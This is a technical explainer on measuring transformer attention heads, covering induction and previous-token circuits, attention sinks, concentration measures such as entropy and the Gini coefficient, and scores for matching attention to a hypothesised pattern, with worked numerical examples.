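# Measuring whether trained transformer attention matches a hypothesised circuit or attention pattern

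## What is an attention pattern, and what does it mean to match one?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes little more than which token it is. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. A layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

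Researchers who reverse-engineer trained models often have a hypothesis about which tokens a given head attends to, such as the previous token or an earlier mention of the same name. To test it, they have to write down the expected attention pattern and compare it with the attention weights the model produces.

### How a head computes its weights

For every token, a head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Suppose the model is processing position i, the query position. The head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position j, the key position. The result is a score, and it is higher the better the two vectors line up. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, write the whole step as

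$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

Q and K contain the queries and keys, one row per token, and d is the length of each query or key vector. M is the causal mask. It adds 0 to the score when the key is at or before the query position, and minus infinity when the key comes later, so that the model can't use the tokens it is supposed to predict. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row. Future positions get a weight of exactly 0, and the remaining weights are positive and sum to 1.

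Suppose that in the sequence A B C A B C, a head's scores at position 4 (the second A) for the four visible positions are 0, 3, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 1, 20.1, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.04, 0.87, 0.04 and 0.04. These weights are row 4 of the matrix A, and they mean that 87% of the head's weighted average at the second A comes from the first B. Row 1 is the same for every head, because the first token can attend only to itself and so has a weight of 1. A head computes a new matrix for each text, so any claim about "the" pattern of a head is a claim about a rule that holds across texts.

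The attention matrix also omits what information a head moves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is separable from where the head attends. Queries and keys determine where it attends, while the value and output matrices, which the attention pattern does not reflect, determine what it moves.

### Two heads that form a circuit

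A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. For example, a story might mention "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Mr D" appears again, an induction head attends from "D" to the earlier "urs" and makes the model more likely to predict "urs" next.

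No head can do this on its own. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain, a head computes each score from just two vectors, one at the query position and one at the key position. Whether "urs" is the right place to attend depends on the token before it, which is at neither. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. On A B C A B C it goes like this:

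1. At position 2, the previous-token head attends to position 1 and copies information about A into B's vector. That vector now encodes "B, preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key at position 2 from the "preceded by A" part.
3. At position 4, the induction head's query encodes "A". It lines up with the key at position 2, and most of the weight goes there.
4. The induction head copies B from position 2 into the vector at position 4, which raises the model's probability for B. The fifth token is indeed B.

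Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction circuit in two-layer models that had attention heads but no feed-forward networks, and they describe its mechanism as shifting the keys by one token. It is the standard small example of a circuit, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, define as a sub-graph of the model's computation responsible for a specific behaviour. Here the two heads are the nodes and the information that passes between them is the edge. Attention matrices show where each head attends, but not what information passes between the heads. Elhage and colleagues point out that some models can use a different algorithm for induction, based on position information, and a perfect induction pattern would look the same under either algorithm.

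### Writing down the target

A target pattern is the hypothesis in the form of a matrix, with a 1 wherever a query position should attend to a key position. For the previous-token head on A B C A B C it looks like this, with dashes for a row that has no target:

| Query | 1: A | 2: B | 3: C | 4: A | 5: B | 6: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2: B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
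| 3: C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6: C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

And for the induction head:

| Query | 1: A | 2: B | 3: C | 4: A | 5: B | 6: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2: B | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3: C | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4: A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
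| 6: C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The induction pattern has no target in rows 1 to 3, because none of those tokens has occurred before. The head's attention in those rows is therefore not evidence for or against the hypothesis, unless the hypothesis also covers what a head does when there is no match. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research covered this case in a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, using an idealised induction pattern that attended to exact matches and otherwise to the first token. If a third A followed at position 7, it would have two earlier copies, and the researcher would have to decide whether positions 2 and 5 both count as targets.

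Even careful prose is a poor substitute for the attention matrix. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Copying means that the head's output makes the model more likely to predict the attended token. Prefix matching means, in the paper's corrected wording, that the head attends to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". Read literally, this has the second A attend to position 3, because C comes just before that A, but the next sentence of the definition makes clear that Olsson and colleagues mean position 2. A correction in September 2022 seems to have introduced the error.

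### Concentration and match

Two properties of a head are easy to run together. Concentration is about how few key positions receive most of a query's attention, whichever positions they are. Match is about whether the attention falls on the positions that the target pattern names. Here is row 4 of A B C A B C again, for four imaginary heads (positions 5 and 6 are invisible and get 0):

| Head | 1: A | 2: B (induction target) | 3: C | 4: A |
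|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal induction head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal previous-token head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Head fixed on the first token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head with even attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The induction head, the previous-token head and the head fixed on the first token each put all their attention on one position, but only the induction head matches the induction target. Treating sharpness as evidence of induction would therefore be wrong for two of the three sharp heads in this table. The even head puts 0.25 on the target only because it spreads its attention equally over four positions.

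A trained attention head can match a hypothesised pattern without giving any single token a large weight. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) trains a small transformer with four heads on a synthetic task in which every token carries one of two tags, and the query should draw on the tokens that share its tag. Two of the heads put essentially all their attention on same-tag tokens, which is a nearly perfect match. Of the other two, one prefers the opposite tag and one is close to indifferent. But the context holds 5,000 tokens and roughly half of them share the query's tag, so in the two matching heads each of these tokens gets a weight of only about 0.0004, compared with 0.0002 if attention were spread evenly over the whole context. Scanning the attention matrix for large weights would therefore miss the match.

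The target pattern can be uniform attention, which gives every visible position equal weight. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-made constructions, builds such a head by setting the query and key matrices to zero, so that every score is 0 and the softmax output is uniform. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that uniform attention is favourable for a transitive inference task (from "A beats B" and "B beats C", infer "A beats C"). In a transformer trained on the task, the attention weights were very close to uniform at all positions. That head matches its target almost perfectly, although its concentration is close to the lowest possible.

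### The attention sink

Heads fixed on the first token are very common in real language models. An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a great deal of attention regardless of the text. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), but *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation back to 2019, when other researchers called it "null attention" or a "no-op". *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token in GPT-2 Medium receives 52% of all attention and is the most attended position for 76% of query-head pairs. Barbero and colleagues put the share of attention at almost 80% for a typical prompt in the much larger Llama 405B. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. By that measure,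 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on natural text, and 91% had one even on random tokens.

A sink token gets a lot of attention but carries little information, so a large weight alone doesn't make a token a sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress this mismatch in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. A common explanation is that the softmax makes each row sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Two experiments fit this explanation well. When Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to a fixed sum, no sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax but added a learned gate that can scale a head's output down towards zero, and the first token's average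 share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Sinks are therefore a product of the usual architecture, and some newer models depart from it. In the models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator that allows it to attend to no token, so a row of weights over the real tokens can sum to less than 1.

Comparing a head with a target pattern is difficult because the same head often produces both the pattern and an attention sink. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to the first token, and did nothing, whenever the current token had not appeared earlier. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends very sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token's value vector is the smallest in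 their example, so attending to it adds little to the model's computation. Averaged over all the rows of an ordinary text with few apostrophes, this head would look like a plain sink, even though it matches the hypothesis exactly on the rows where the previous token is an apostrophe. The choice of rows to average over is therefore part of the hypothesis.

### Where target patterns come from

Some targets come from a construction, meaning a set of weights or a program that provably solves a task. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate into attention patterns. It also trained three transformers towards the patterns prescribed by RASP programs for tasks such as sorting. All three got more than 99% of output tokens right, and their attention looked clearly similar to the compiled programs' attention. This is good evidence that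 a transformer can learn the patterns, but not that it would find them without being trained towards them. The even attention in *Boule or Baguette?* and trained models on k-hop tasks, which chain several induction steps together, are better tests of that.

Other targets come from a circuit already found in a different model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) takes classes of heads scored in GPT-2 small, including previous-token and induction heads, and scores the heads of BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct for the same classes. Tom Lieberum did something similar in another replication printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper, and found apparent induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. On a passage whose first paragraph appeared twice, almost every repeated token attended to the token after its first copy. A borrowed target is useful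 because it was defined without looking at the heads being tested, so those heads can fail to match it.

A target that comes from inspecting the model itself doesn't provide an independent test. Someone plots a few hundred attention matrices, notices a head with a striking pattern, names the pattern and then measures how well the head fits it. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or "double dipping" (*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* uses both terms), because the same data is used to choose what to test and then to test it. With hundreds of heads to choose from, part of the best-looking head's score will be due to luck.

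Choosing heads on one part of the data and scoring them on another guards against heads that match a pattern by luck. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which measures attention to particular letters in a prompt, used held-out blocks of conversation to choose the small set of heads that carried most of that attention, so no trial was used for both selection and evaluation. This method is less effective against a hypothesis that fits only one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) illustrates the problem for neurons rather than heads. Within each dataset, the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly showed a consistent, readable pattern, but the pattern changed from one dataset to the next. Holding back some sentences from the same dataset would not have exposed the problem. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on a different kind of text. They had first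 noticed the pattern on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, and said that one text could not justify much confidence. So they ran the heads on random tokens repeated three times, where the usual statistics of English are no help, and the pattern was still there.

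## How is the concentration of attention measured?

Measuring how concentrated a head's attention is does not require a target pattern, so it is an easy first check on a model with hundreds of heads. But at least eight measures of concentration are in use, and they can rank the same two heads differently.

### The measures

Each row of the attention matrix contains one query's weights, $p_1$ to $p_n$, on its n visible keys. The table shows each measure's value for a row when the weights are all equal and when one key has all the weight.

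| Measure | Formula | Even attention | All on one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | $\max_j p_j$ | 1/n | 1 |
| Top-k mass | sum of the k largest weights | k/n | 1 |
| Shannon entropy, H | $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ | log n | 0 |
| Normalised entropy | $H / \log n$ | 1 | 0 |
| Effective number of keys | $\exp(H)$ | n | 1 |
| Inverse sum of squares | $1 / \sum_j p_j^2$ | n | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | $\frac{2}{n}\sum_j j\,p_{(j)} - \frac{n+1}{n}$ | 0 | 1 − 1/n |
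| Share below a cutoff c | number of weights under c, divided by n | 0 if c ≤ 1/n, otherwise 1 | 1 − 1/n |

These two values are the ends of the range for every measure except the share below a cutoff. In the Gini formula, $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(n)}$ are the same weights sorted from smallest to largest.

*LoopVL* (2026), a paper on a vision-language model, states the two conventions needed to compute entropy: logarithms are natural, and 0 log 0 counts as 0. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. For example, four keys with equal weights have an entropy of about 1.39, and its exponential is 4. The exponential is therefore called the "effective number of keys".

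Raw entropy tends to grow with the number of visible keys, n, so *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, divides it by log n. This normalised entropy needs careful interpretation on long texts, because the effective number of keys, exp(H), equals n raised to the power of the normalised entropy. A value of 0.5 means 10 effective keys out of 100, but 100 out of 10,000. A head that attends evenly to 2,500 of 5,000 tokens, as in the two-tag task described earlier, has a normalised entropy of 0.92, which looks almost even although the head gives no weight to half of the context.

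The Gini coefficient is a measure of income inequality from economics. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, use it to decide how much each head of an image model should count in an explanation. They prefer it to entropy because its values lie between 0 and 1. However, normalised entropy also lies between 0 and 1, and the Gini coefficient never reaches 1. Its maximum is 0.9 for ten keys and 0.5 for two.

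The share of attention weights below a cutoff is the easiest measure both to compute and to get wrong. With 1,000 visible keys, perfectly even attention gives each key a weight of 0.001. If the cutoff is 0.01, every weight falls below it and the head looks extremely concentrated.

Top-k mass is the share of attention that goes to the k most-attended keys. Other measures count how many keys are needed to reach a given share. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) takes the smallest set of keys that holds half of a head's attention, and Li and colleagues count the keys needed to reach 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of the attention.

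### Two rows that the measures rank differently

Suppose two queries each have ten visible keys. Row X has a weight of 0.5 on one key and about 0.056 on each of the other nine. Row Y has a weight of 0.25 on each of four keys and zero on the other six.

| Measure | X | Y | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | X |
| Top-2 mass | 0.56 | 0.50 | X |
| Top-4 mass | 0.67 | 1.00 | Y |
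| Shannon entropy | 1.79 | 1.39 | Y |
| Normalised entropy | 0.78 | 0.60 | Y |
| Effective number, exp(H) | 6.0 | 4.0 | Y |
| Inverse sum of squares | 3.6 | 4.0 | X |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.60 | Y |
| Share below 0.01 | 0 | 0.60 | Y |
| Share below 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | X |

The disagreement comes from X's nine small weights. Together they hold half of the attention and contribute 1.45 of X's entropy of 1.79, or 81%. Squaring makes small numbers much smaller, so these nine weights contribute only 10% of X's sum of squares. Entropy is more sensitive to the tail than a ratio of squares, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out for the spread of text embeddings, where the mathematics is the same.

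Both effective numbers belong to one family, which ecologists call Hill numbers and use to count the species in a habitat:

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_j p_j^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At q = 0 this counts the keys with nonzero weight. As q approaches 1 it becomes exp(H), at q = 2 it is the inverse sum of squares, and as q goes to infinity it becomes 1 divided by the largest weight. For X these four values are 10, 6, 3.6 and 2. For Y they are all 4, because Y spreads its weight evenly over four keys. Raising q puts more emphasis on the large weights, so X becomes more concentrated than Y somewhere between q = 1 and q = 2.

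The Gini coefficient depends on the ranking of the weights, and Y's six empty keys raise it. When attention is spread evenly over m of a row's n keys, the coefficient is 1 − m/n.

Comparing the top-k mass of two rows at every k is a quick way to check whether the choice of measure matters. If one row's top-k mass is at least as large as the other's at every k, that row is at least as concentrated by every measure in the table except the share below a cutoff. Here, X has the larger top-k mass at k = 1 and k = 2, and Y has the larger from k = 3 to k = 9, so which row is more concentrated depends on the measure.

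The choice of measure depends on what the hypothesis says about the rest of the weights. If a head is supposed to copy information from one token, as previous-token and induction heads are, the largest weight is the natural choice. X is closer to such a head than Y, since half of its weighted average comes from one place. If the hypothesis names several targets, such as all three earlier mentions of a name, top-k mass with k = 3 is more suitable, because a head that divides its attention evenly among three tokens has a largest weight of only 0.33.

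An effective number works well when the hypothesis is only that the head selects a few tokens, without specifying how many. exp(H) is stricter than the inverse sum of squares, because a faint background over many keys raises exp(H) a lot but has little effect on the inverse sum of squares. The Gini coefficient suits the claim that a head leaves most of the context out, and Y is the better example of such a head. If the hypothesis is uniform attention, normalised entropy should be close to 1, and the 2,500-token example shows that it has to be very close on long texts.

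### The name "participation ratio"

In *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention*, Cohen (2026) calls the inverse sum of squares the participation ratio. Cohen describes a head on a given prompt as near "hard max" (all the attention on one key) when this ratio, averaged over the head's queries, is at most 16. The name comes from physics, and other papers on attention use it for different objects.

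Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses the participation ratio for a head's outputs. Xu runs a head on many texts, stacks its output vectors into a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, which show how much the outputs vary in each direction. To get the participation ratio, Xu divides the squared singular values by their sum, computes the entropy of the results and takes its exponential. This ratio counts directions in the output, not keys, and its formula uses entropy where Cohen's uses squares.

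The two quantities can move in opposite directions. An ideal previous-token head attends to one key per query, so Cohen's ratio is 1. But the previous token and the head's output vary from text to text, so Xu's ratio can be high. Both ratios are 1 for a head that attends only to a start token that is the same in every text.

*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) uses the participation ratio to describe the eigenvalues of an operator built from the attention matrix, while *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) uses it to count how many heads share the attention to one position. A reported participation ratio is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

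### From one query to a whole head

Every formula so far describes a single row, but a head produces one row per token. Papers usually report an average over these rows, which can mislead in several ways.

Early queries have few visible keys. In the first row, the largest weight is always 1 and the entropy is always 0. If a head attends evenly over a text of ten tokens, its largest weight is 0.1 at the last token but averages 0.29 over all ten rows. Its entropy is 2.30 at the last token but averages 1.51. Dividing that average by log 10 gives 0.66, which wrongly suggests that the head is moderately selective.

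Dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of its number of visible keys makes rows with different numbers of visible keys comparable. Li and colleagues do this, and *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) likewise specifies the effective context length under the causal mask. The first row has to be left out because it has only one visible key, and log 1 is 0. *Integral Transformer* (2025) avoids comparing rows within a text by measuring entropy only at the last token, which has the most visible keys. This is simpler, but it yields only one row per text, and the hypothesis may have no target in that row.

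A head may also be sharp on some queries and diffuse on others. Suppose a head puts all its attention on one key for half of its queries and attends evenly to 100 keys for the other half. Its average entropy is 2.30, which corresponds to ten effective keys, the same as for a head that always attends evenly to ten, even though it never attends to ten keys on any query. Averaging the effective number of keys instead gives 50.5, which doesn't match any query either. A histogram over queries would show the two groups.

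If a head is hypothesised to be sharper for certain queries, it is better to average those rows separately. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Induction Meets Biology* for models that read protein sequences, in which stretches of amino acids often repeat. They had noticed that some heads other than the induction heads seemed sharper when the query was inside a repeat. So they took the average largest weight over queries inside repeats, divided it by the average over the other queries, and used the logarithm of the ratio as a score. A positive score means the head is sharper inside repeats. Some of the heads that favour particular amino acids scored highly, which a single average over all queries would have hidden.

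The result also depends on whether attention is averaged before or after the measure is computed. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, warns against averaging attention matrices before taking the entropy. Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies. For example, if one head puts all its attention on the previous token and another puts all of it on the first token, each has one effective key, but their average has two. Li and colleagues average all the heads in a layer before computing entropy. This suits their question about tokens, but the result describes the layer and can be high even if every head in it is sharp. *LoopVL* computes entropy for each query separately but computes the Gini coefficient from attention already averaged over queries, so the formula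 is not the only difference between the two results.

Papers that use the Gini coefficient also commonly pool the whole matrix. Buratti and colleagues sort all of a head's weights into one list, and *MAGIC* (2026), which covers hallucination detection in medical image models, flattens the weights from the answer to the text and to the image in the same way. In Buratti and colleagues' image models, every query can attend to every image patch, so no causal mask distorts the result. Pooling a causal matrix is riskier. For the perfectly even head on ten tokens, every row has a Gini coefficient of 0, but the coefficient of the pooled visible weights is 0.30, because early rows contain larger weights than late ones. Including the masked zeros raises it to about 0.6.

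### Very small weights

On long texts many weights are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and multiplying that by zero gives "not a number", which then spoils every average it enters. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, met this problem when they ranked heads by entropy, and they compare two repairs that use a small constant ε:

$$-\sum_j p_j \log(p_j + \varepsilon) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sum_j (p_j + \varepsilon)\log(p_j + \varepsilon)$$

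They choose the version with ε in both places and argue that it keeps heads in the same order when ε is small enough. How small ε must be depends on the heads and the length of the text, because each empty key adds about −ε log ε to the entropy. With ε = 10⁻⁶, 10,000 empty keys add about 0.14, which is enough to swap two similar heads. With ε = 10⁻¹², the addition is negligible. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) uses ε = 10⁻¹², but only inside the logarithm.

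In 16-bit floating point, a common format for running models, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so an ε of 10⁻¹² rounds to zero and has no effect. Xu switched to 32-bit numbers for early training checkpoints of one model because baseline attention values were too small for 16 bits. The simplest solution is to compute the softmax and the entropy in 32 bits and to set 0 log 0 to 0 explicitly.

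### How a sink creates apparent concentration

In ordinary language models, the attention sink distorts these measures most. It can make a head look focused by any of them even if the head spreads the rest of its weight over all the other tokens.

Take a query with 101 visible keys that puts 0.7 on the first token and divides the remaining 0.3 evenly among the other 100:

| Measure | With the first token | Without it |
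|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Effective number, exp(H) | 7.3 | 100 |
| Inverse sum of squares | 2.0 | 100 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.69 | 0 |

The column on the right uses the other 100 weights, divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. The head does not select among those tokens. The inverse sum of squares gives the most misleading effective number here because it depends heavily on the largest weight. If every query of a head puts at least a quarter of its attention on the first token, the head meets Cohen's threshold of 16 however it distributes the rest.

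*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports how removing the first token changes attention entropy in Llama models on educational web text. In LLaMA-8B, the mean entropy over all layers and heads was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of keys, which rises from 3.4 to 13.6, a factor of four. Mean entropy rose from 1.21 to 2.54 in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.40 to 2.42 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

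An exact formula connects the two entropies of a row. If s is the weight on the sink and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling, then

$$H = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

The terms in s alone never exceed 0.69. The last term shrinks as the sink grows, however diffuse the remaining attention is. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an average weight of 0.708 on the first token in LLaMA-8B. With that weight and 2.61, the formula gives 1.37, not far from the measured 1.21. An exact match is unlikely because the formula applies to each row separately and the sink's weight varies between rows.

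Low entropy can therefore be interpreted in opposite ways. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats it as a symptom of sinks, including sinks on tokens other than the first. In work on pruning, which removes heads to make models smaller, Guo and Sheridan describe the common assumption that heads with low entropy are important. Entropy alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right for a given head.

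It is therefore best to report both the weight on the sink and the concentration of the remaining weights after rescaling. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a score for each head, based on the attention that the start token attracts, which could serve as the first number. Santiago Toledo and Martínez rescale in this way in image models, but they do so because the special token they remove has no location in the image. The sink's weight still has to be reported because rescaling can magnify something trivial. If a head puts 0.99 of its attention on the first token, the rescaled row describes only the remaining 1%. That 1% may matter more to the output than it seems, because attention weights leave out the size of the value vectors. The same two numbers are needed for models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose visible weights can sum to less than 1, with the missing weight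 replacing the sink's weight.

Removing the first token isn't always enough. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B have several sinks, and any that remain will still lower the entropy. The first token's weight belongs in the measurement for rows where the hypothesis predicts attention to that token, as Scherlis's idealised induction pattern does when there is no match.

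## How is the match to an intended pattern scored?

A match score compares a head's attention weights with a target pattern. Most papers on induction heads report the share of attention that lands on the target, but scores with the same name average over different rows and handle multiple targets differently. Two papers also describe a different target token from the usual one.

### The main scores

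Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that query i gives to key j. Let $T_{ij}$ be 1 if the target pattern names key j for query i, and 0 if it doesn't. The share of row i's attention that falls on its targets is

$$m_i = \sum_j T_{ij}A_{ij}$$

Target mass is the average of this share over R, the set of rows that have a target:

$$\text{target mass} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} m_i$$

A target mass of 0.6 means that queries give, on average, 60% of their attention to the target. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) uses the name "previous-token mass" when the target is the preceding token. For induction, it divides the attention on the target by what the target would receive if attention were spread evenly, which is a form of selectivity ratio.

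Argmax accuracy is the share of rows in R whose largest weight falls on a target. It doesn't depend on how much larger that weight is than the others. A row counts as correct if the head puts 0.3 on the target and 0.01 on each of 70 other keys, but as incorrect if it puts 0.45 on the target and 0.55 on the first token. Many heads in ordinary language models have attention sinks, so the second case is common enough to make raw argmax accuracy a risky measure.

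Another approach is to subtract the attention on wrong candidates. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on problems whose context lists pairs of items and says which item in each pair ranks higher. The model then has to give the order of a queried pair. To find heads that look up the answer in the context, they defined "induction strength" as the query's attention to the correct context token minus its average attention to the incorrect ones:

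$$A_{ic} - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{j \in W} A_{ij}$$

Here c is the correct token and W is the set of incorrect ones. Uniform attention scores 0 regardless of text length, which is an advantage over target mass. But the subtracted term shrinks as the number of wrong candidates grows. The context in this task holds 12 pairs, so if each wrong pair counts as one candidate, the subtracted average can't exceed 1/11, or 0.09, and induction strength is nearly the same as target mass. Induction strength is more useful when there are one or two strong distractors. With a single wrong candidate, a head that puts 0.5 on each of the two tokens has a target mass of 0.5 and an induction strength of 0.

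The remaining scores compare the whole row of attention weights, a, with a target distribution, t. If a row has k targets, t usually gives each of them 1/k, although a hypothesis can specify other shares.

| Score for one row | Formula | Perfect match | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | $\sum_j \lvert a_j - t_j \rvert$ | 0 | 2 |
| Cosine similarity | $\sum_j a_j t_j \,/\, \sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 \sum_j t_j^2}$ | 1 | 0 |
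| KL divergence | $\sum_j t_j \log(t_j / a_j)$ | 0 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(t, b) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(a, b)$, with $b = (a+t)/2$ | 0 | log 2, or 0.69 |

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping a and t makes it infinite if the head puts any weight off the target, and a softmax gives every visible key some weight. Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares both distributions with their average, b. Work on k-hop tasks uses a normalised inner product, which is related to cosine similarity.

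### Two heads with the same target mass

Suppose a query has ten visible keys and its target is position 5. Two heads each put 0.6 of their attention on the target. The "sink head" puts its other 0.4 on the first token, and the "neighbour head" puts 0.2 on each of positions 4 and 6. The last two columns show the scores after removing the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1.

| Score | Sink head | Neighbour head | Sink head, no first token | Neighbour head, no first token |
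|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target mass | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Largest weight on the target? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Induction strength against all other keys | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Induction strength against positions 4 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Absolute difference | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
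| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

With the first token included, most of the scores are the same for both heads. This is because, if a row has one target and the head puts attention mass m on it, the absolute difference is 2(1 − m), the KL divergence is −log m, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence also depends only on m. For a previous-token or induction head with one target per row, these three distances therefore add no information about a row beyond its target mass.

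Two heads with the same average target mass can have different average KL divergences. A head that puts 1 on the target in half of its rows and 0.01 in the other half has an average target mass of about 0.5, the same as a head that puts 0.5 on the target in every row. The average KL divergence is 2.30 for the first head and 0.69 for the second. KL is therefore a good choice for testing whether a head attends to the target on every row, but not if a few failures are acceptable.

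Cosine similarity does separate the two heads, but it scores the neighbour head higher. Its formula divides by the length of the attention vector, which is greater when the misplaced attention is all on one token. For most hypotheses the neighbour head should score lower, because attention to the first token usually moves little information, as with the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, while attention to positions 4 and 6 mixes the wrong tokens into the head's output. The version of induction strength that counts only the neighbours as wrong ranks the heads more sensibly, but only because someone chose those candidates in advance.

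Removing the first token gives the sink head a perfect score and leaves the neighbour head's score almost unchanged. This is reasonable if the hypothesis is about how the head divides its attention among the other tokens, but it overstates the match if the hypothesis is that most of the attention reaches the target. The sink's weight should therefore be reported with the score, as it is for concentration. Argmax accuracy can change even more abruptly, rising from 0 to 100% for the head with 0.45 on the target and 0.55 on the first token.

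### Rows with several valid targets

A name may have three earlier mentions, all of which fit the hypothesis. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on a single mention and another puts 0.3 on each of the three. Both put the remaining 0.1 on one unrelated token.

| Score | 0.9 on one mention | 0.3 on each mention |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the targets | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average per target | 0.30 | 0.30 |
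| Largest weight on a target | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Absolute difference from an even split | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| Cosine similarity with an even split | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| KL divergence from an even split | infinite | 0.11 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from an even split | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The total is the target mass, and it measures whether the attention falls on valid tokens at all. The average per target is useful for comparing a typical valid token with a typical invalid one, but it falls as the number of targets grows. Even a perfect head can't average more than 0.33 over three. The largest weight shows whether the head picks out one mention. The last four rows test a stronger hypothesis, that the head divides its attention evenly, and the first head fails it badly. (A real softmax would give the two neglected mentions a tiny weight, so the KL divergence would be very large instead of infinite.)

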